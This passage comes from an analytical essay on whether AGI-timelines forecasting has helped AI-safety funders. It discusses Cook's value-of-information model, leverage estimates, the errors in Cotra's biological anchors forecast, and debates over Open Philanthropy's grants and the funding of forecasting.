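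Even for a pause campaign like Elmore's, the best choice of whom to lobby may depend on the date. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, also wants AI companies to pause or greatly slow down, but expects superintelligence by about early 2028 if nobody intervenes. That leaves 6 to 12 months to act in many of the scenarios where a pause is necessary. Jurkovic therefore recommends lobbying the companies themselves and the California government, and turning to Congress or the Trump administration only if a serious AI incident happens first.

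Shulman has argued elsewhere that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. Elmore thinks trying to pick the moment is too clever, since the public needs time to get used to the idea and a campaign gains influence by using it. On Elmore's view the campaign should start now whatever the timeline, while on Shulman's a good forecast of the critical period would be among the most useful things a campaigner could have.

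Mowshowitz reasonably suggests that any plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, or if it assumes that everything decisive will happen then and has no fallback.

### What accurate timelines would gain a funder

Cook's 2022 model estimates how much worse a funder does by planning for the wrong AGI date. In the model, a single funder pays for all work on AI risk and must decide how fast to spend its money on research and on getting the results adopted. Spending early helps if AGI is close, but leaves less for later. Utility is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted so that later success counts for less.

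Cook considered short timelines, with a median of 2027, and medium timelines, with a median of 2039. The main example gives these utilities:

| Spending schedule | Timelines are short | Timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Best for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

If timelines are short, a funder that was wrongly certain of medium ones can raise its utility from 0.178 to 0.213 by changing its schedule, a gain of 20%. If timelines are medium, a funder that was wrongly certain of short ones can raise its utility from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. Cook's opening summary reverses these, with 40% for the first correction and 20% for the second. The worked figures are more reliable because they match Cook's later conclusion that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain.

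Few funders are completely certain, so a more useful figure is the value of perfect information at 50% credence. A funder that learned the truth first would average (0.213 + 0.172) / 2 = 0.1925. Without that knowledge, it would average 0.170 with the schedule for short timelines and 0.175 with the one for medium timelines. Hence:

$$\text{EVPI} \le 0.1925 - 0.175 = 0.0175$$

That is 10% of 0.175. It is an upper limit because a compromise schedule might do better than either of these two without new information. Even at its highest, at about 56% credence in short timelines, the limit is only about 0.02, or 11%. A study that is right 70% of the time would add 0.0055, or about 3%, for a funder at 50% credence that could choose only between these two schedules.

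Small changes in belief are worth even less. Cook found almost no gain when credence moved by less than 10 percentage points. A small change in credence changes the best schedule only slightly, and a slightly wrong schedule does almost as well as the best one. This supports Elmore's complaint about constant updates, but it doesn't support refusing to reconsider after a change as large as the one in November 2026.

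Cook also modeled a community deciding when to stop building its capacity and start using it. In this model, wrongly acting on short timelines loses more utility, yielding 0.148 when 0.217 was possible. But by the same calculation, perfect information at 50% credence adds at most 0.0105 in utility, or about 6%. An uncertain community can adopt the schedule for medium timelines because it still does fairly well if timelines are short.

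The 10% gain is 0.0175, or nearly two percentage points of (discounted) probability that AGI goes well. That would justify a great deal of research for a funder with the whole field's budget. However, Cook's inputs were guesses, and the median for short timelines, which was five years away in 2022, is now next year. Cook also thought the field was spending much too slowly even for medium timelines. Correcting that would have required no new forecast and gained about as much as the largest possible correction to timelines.

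### Which forecast does a funder need?

A funder should weigh each possible date by its probability and by its leverage. Forethought treats leverage as the product of two factors. For work to prevent an AI takeover, the factors are the reduction in risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. For work to improve that future in other ways, they are the size of the improvement and the chance of avoiding a takeover.

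Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good the future would be if AI doesn't take over. Their estimates were 29% and 54% higher if AI fully automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, mainly because a rushed transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Well-informed researchers who can start immediately may be able to do that, but funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027, so Forethought suggests they focus on 2035. It suggests that people trying to improve the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk focus on around 2045.

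These estimates are rough, and Forethought acknowledges that making them on another day could have reversed the ranking. But if they are even roughly right, a funder working to prevent takeover needs to know how likely AI is to arrive in the mid-2030s, which a median arrival date doesn't show.

The funder must also decide what event to forecast. Mowshowitz lists several that people call "timelines", from AI taking over AI research to the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and these could be far apart in time. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. A precise date for AGI would not settle their disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff.

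Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) proposes forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then adjusting for leverage. Levin takes the first set of figures below from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The leverage multipliers are crudely adapted from answers to a different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
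|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take all of 2027 and 2028, then make the person 40% more effective until the end of 2036. With a single median date of late 2033, the two options come out even, because five years of improved work equal seven years of ordinary work. With Greenblatt's shares, the student gives up 15 points of influence before 2029 and gains 18, which is 40% of the 45 points from 2029 through 2036, so the degree is worth taking. After the adjustment for leverage, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so it is better to start work at once.

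This choice depends more on the multiplier than on the date. The degree stops being worthwhile if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would be worthwhile only if the share of important decisions before 2029 fell from 15% to below 6%, assuming the share for 2029 to 2036 stayed the same. Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", so for a choice like this, research on leverage could be worth more than another forecast of when AI will arrive.

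## Did the research inform anyone, and did it change what they did?

Cotra's forecast is the best one to test for accuracy, because she published each input separately and six years have passed. In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared those inputs with what happened. He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's later model against data from Epoch AI.

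### What biological anchors got right and wrong

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. They made a small mistake by ignoring the growing length of training runs, and a larger one by expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year. By Epoch AI's figures, the gain was about 200%. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months, rather than every two to three years, as Cotra had expected.

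They expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how well algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year while spending rose quickly. Epoch AI's figure is 10.7-fold. Over five years, that means growth of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the difference, counted in powers of ten. The median from Davidson's model moved from 2043 to 2030 when Crox reran it with Epoch AI's figures.

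Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That rate implies a gain of only 68% a year, and Cotra assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet aim directly at a transformative model as they can at a narrow test. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

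Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist, a critic at the time, complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This seems right, since Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Better evidence on algorithms would probably have been worth more than all the other anchors together. But Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress, so someone would have had to collect that evidence first. Epoch AI's data later supplied the correction, which is a point in favor of funding measurement.

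Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, noticed that Cotra had given algorithmic progress a single value instead of a range. With a range, she could have calculated how much the date depended on algorithmic progress, and would probably have judged early dates more likely.

Another possible flaw came to light only in 2026. Cotra's allowance for the inefficiency of human designs was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of the comparisons behind it, such as those of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with algorithms and would have produced much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later.

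A critic on the forum LessWrong was harsher than Alexander. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how much computation it takes to build a mind. The critic argued that if a method produces such an estimate, its other estimates shouldn't be trusted either, even if the extreme anchors cancel out. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain why the forecast date was too late, since the main error was in the growth rate.

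The rebuttal also disputed Alexander's view that no change of method had made the forecast obsolete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, had predicted such a change, and since 2024 much progress has come from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count. He credits Yudkowsky with a simpler argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed sooner or people would find another method.

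### Did other forecasters do better?

Some forecasters did much worse. In December 2025 Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* started a long argument about Open Philanthropy's record. One participant recalled that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, had expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that runs would reach $1 billion by 2025. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts with Open Philanthropy funding, said almost everyone was surprised by how fast AI improved on a mathematics test. The better forecasters adjusted after the first surprise.

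Some quick guesses look more accurate than the long report. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probabilities for when AGI would arrive. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which is much closer to most current forecasts than 2050 is. But the guesses spanned 55 years, and a funder in 2017 could not have known that the middle one would be close to later forecasts.

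Earlier forecasters had also come close with a cruder method. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers' speed with the number of operations a brain performs each second, and in about 2000 they predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, then changed his date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Because the method allowed such different answers, it deserves little credit for one that looks right.

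All these judgments compare old forecasts with newer ones, because AGI has not arrived. titotal made this objection to Yudkowsky. Matthew Barnett added that Cotra had forecast a very demanding milestone, AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. His own median for that is about 2045, so he still considers her date reasonable.

### Did the forecast control the money?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized Open Philanthropy's timelines as badly reasoned and "in control of funding". He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like those in Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of AI catastrophe at about 5%. He was unimpressed that staff were free to disagree, and asked whether anyone who expected AI within 30 years, or put the risk of ruin above 10%, had controlled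 substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Nor did he accept conceding a 10% chance of AI by 2036 as a defense, comparing it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of trouble within the week while others try to fill the lifeboats.

Karnofsky replied that in 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031. But he wrote that a chance of 10% to 50% by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only 10, 5 or 3 years.

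Karnofsky also denied that bad predictions imply bad decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge without working out the probability of every future price. Karnofsky often tries to put as little effort into a forecast as he can while still deciding well. He thinks doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some treated the amount of money given away as a measure of success.

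Others in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defended the grants on similar grounds. A researcher who had worked at a group funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 was roughly a median of 30 years until AI and a 10% risk of ruin. But the researcher thought this made little difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to act on shorter timelines, where they have more influence. Another commenter believed most of the AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than those figures. If Open Philanthropy had simply assumed that AI was more than 30 years away, its grants would have been very different.

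If they are right, the technical grants were sound despite a large error in the forecast, and refining the forecast did little to improve them. Karnofsky's range of 10% to 50% by 2036 covers both Cotra's original estimate and her 2022 revision. The decision was the same throughout that range, so the revision could not improve it. The research could have helped by showing that the true figure was far below 10%, but Karnofsky had thought that unlikely from the start.

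If Yudkowsky is right instead, the forecast did influence the grants, but in the wrong direction. The median of 2050 did not improve the funding of technical research on either account. It may still have improved how money was divided between AI and other causes, which was the decision Cotra was asked to inform. Nobody in the exchange showed how that division would have differed without her report.

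The evidence on both sides consists largely of people's memories. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the median in Cotra's report, which suggests that the median was a poor guide to their views. Someone who helped build Davidson's model said that its basic argument existed by December 2021. Open Philanthropy was therefore developing a case for earlier dates well before ChatGPT, though it published the report afterward. One commenter said that Open Philanthropy, in its own account of a grant to MIRI, gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. That suggests the decision had more to do with reputation than with any forecast.

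### What Kokotajlo did with the model

Cotra's work had a clearer effect on someone who rejected her date. Kokotajlo said in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had gone through her spreadsheet, changed each input to what he considered more accurate, and ended up with a median of about 2030. He had earlier compared her framework to climate scientists' models and thought everyone's timelines should be variations on it. For example, people who believed that data was the real obstacle could raise the amount of computation required.

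Yudkowsky argued that if the same model can give 2050 or 2030, people must be starting with an intuition and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but said that playing with the model had changed his own intuitions, although he found the effect hard to isolate.

Both accounts can be partly true. The 2030 date came from Kokotajlo's inputs, but Cotra had given him a way to work out what they implied, so her research was useful in this case even though its headline number was not. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which reached a far larger audience than her report.

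### The dispute over forecasting

A related argument began in 2026 over whether funders should stop paying for forecasting. Marcus Abramovitch, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued that they should in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and thought this was enough to expect visible results. Animal charities can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and malaria charities to lives saved. Abramovitch saw little evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions, and suspected the funding continues because effective altruists enjoy forecasting.

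The $100 million figure is rough. Abramovitch added up totals from Open Philanthropy's grant records, and he accepted a correction from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group he had wrongly described as receiving millions. The Centre earns most of its income from clients.

Most of the organizations Abramovitch named run platforms, tournaments or forecasting tools, and he did not name Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy also ran its forecasting grants separately from its worldview investigations, and Tereick joined in August 2023 to lead the forecasting grants. On LessWrong, where Abramovitch posted the same essay as *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland agreed that aggregating many people's quick predictions had not achieved much so far. He was more enthusiastic about *AI 2027* and the worldview investigations because he thought their main value lay in new ways of thinking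 about AI. Abramovitch said he had mostly meant the first kind of work.

Platforms could still help a funder decide whose timelines to trust, but in the same discussion, someone who runs annual surveys of AI forecasts gave discouraging evidence. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AGI before 2030 predicted the next year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

Josh Rosenberg, who leads the Forecasting Research Institute, told Abramovitch in reply that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on when to develop more capable systems. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. He could not publish most of the details, though the institute shares them with its funders. The Swift Centre said it was advising a British minister's team. Outsiders can't check whether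 these forecasts changed or improved any decision.

Rosenberg gave one example with a public record. Forecasters in the institute's tournament on threats to human survival predicted that AI would soon do so well on most existing tests that the tests would stop being informative. The tournament also found that progress on these tests would not settle people's disagreements about AI's effects. These findings partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and its announcement cites the tournament. So forecasting contributed to a funding decision, although the decision was to pay for more measurement.

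He also listed citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and major newspapers, which show that people read the work. For timelines in particular, he said the careers organization 80,000 Hours uses forecasts when it advises people. This is probably the most direct influence on decisions that anyone in the dispute described, but it doesn't show that the forecasts improved the advice.

Critics replied that influence can do damage. One noted that superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and thought companies guided by them might adopt worse policies. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Abramovitch also warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will overrate it. Rosenberg conceded that experts and superforecasters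 often underestimate AI progress.

### Possible harms

Timelines research could mislead people who trust a weak model. In 2025 titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, questioning whether it was sound enough to guide decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and awarded titotal $500. They still saw a serious possibility that AI would be better than any human programmer by 2027, and they challenged others to build a better model.

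The best model available may still be too poor to use. The researcher who had defended the technical grants argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that when people start with only vague opinions, even a shaky argument can justify a large change in their views. Another participant objected that people can find weak arguments for any date, so a weak argument for 2050 should hardly change the probability anyone gives it. The researcher accepted this, but thought Cotra's framework had a reasonable chance of being a good way to think about the subject, even if many of its details were wrong. Funders must act on something, but they can reduce the risk of relying on a poor model by looking for other arguments and avoiding projects that would do serious harm if the date were somewhat different.

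Forecasters can also decline to give a number. A LessWrong commenter recalled having to estimate the future market for carbon fiber in cars and finding that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter explained this in the report and, instead of giving an estimate, described how to respond to different events.

A vivid forecast that fails could discredit people who warn about AI. Abramovitch expects this to happen with *AI 2027*, in which most human staff at the leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland shared the worry but thought many people would still give the authors some credit if that happened to staff in 2030 instead.

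Another danger is that researchers defer to one funder's estimate. When Alexander first reviewed Cotra's report, in *Biological Anchors*, he thought Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in the field. Yudkowsky suspects that applicants and forecasters learn what such a funder wants to hear. The superforecasters are a poor example of this, because they expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did. The researcher from the funded group recalled that an Open Philanthropy staff member had refused to share an opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. But the researcher thought many people deferred anyway, mostly because they respected the staff's judgment.

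A funder's own analysts may feel this pressure too. One reader of Alexander's review suggested that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input to keep a respectable-sounding date. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had so little evidence on algorithms to choose from. The reader answered that in her 2022 revision, Cotra had found several other ways to reach an earlier date. There is no good way to settle this, but a funder could commission a second forecast from people who don't depend on it for money.

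Finally, the research might speed up AI development. One participant in the argument with Yudkowsky recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. Such secrecy means that outsiders see only the more cautious published estimates. Another commenter suggested publishing cryptographic hashes of forecasts, which would let people prove later what they had believed without revealing it at the time.

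Staff can also take their expertise to companies that develop AI. Epoch AI drew criticism in 2025 after several of its researchers left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Abramovitch, who works at Mechanize, considers his work there very important for AI safety. Forecasting groups that advise AI companies have drawn similar criticism. The Swift Centre replied that such advice can support tests for dangerous behavior, and another commenter noted that many other safety projects work with the same companies.
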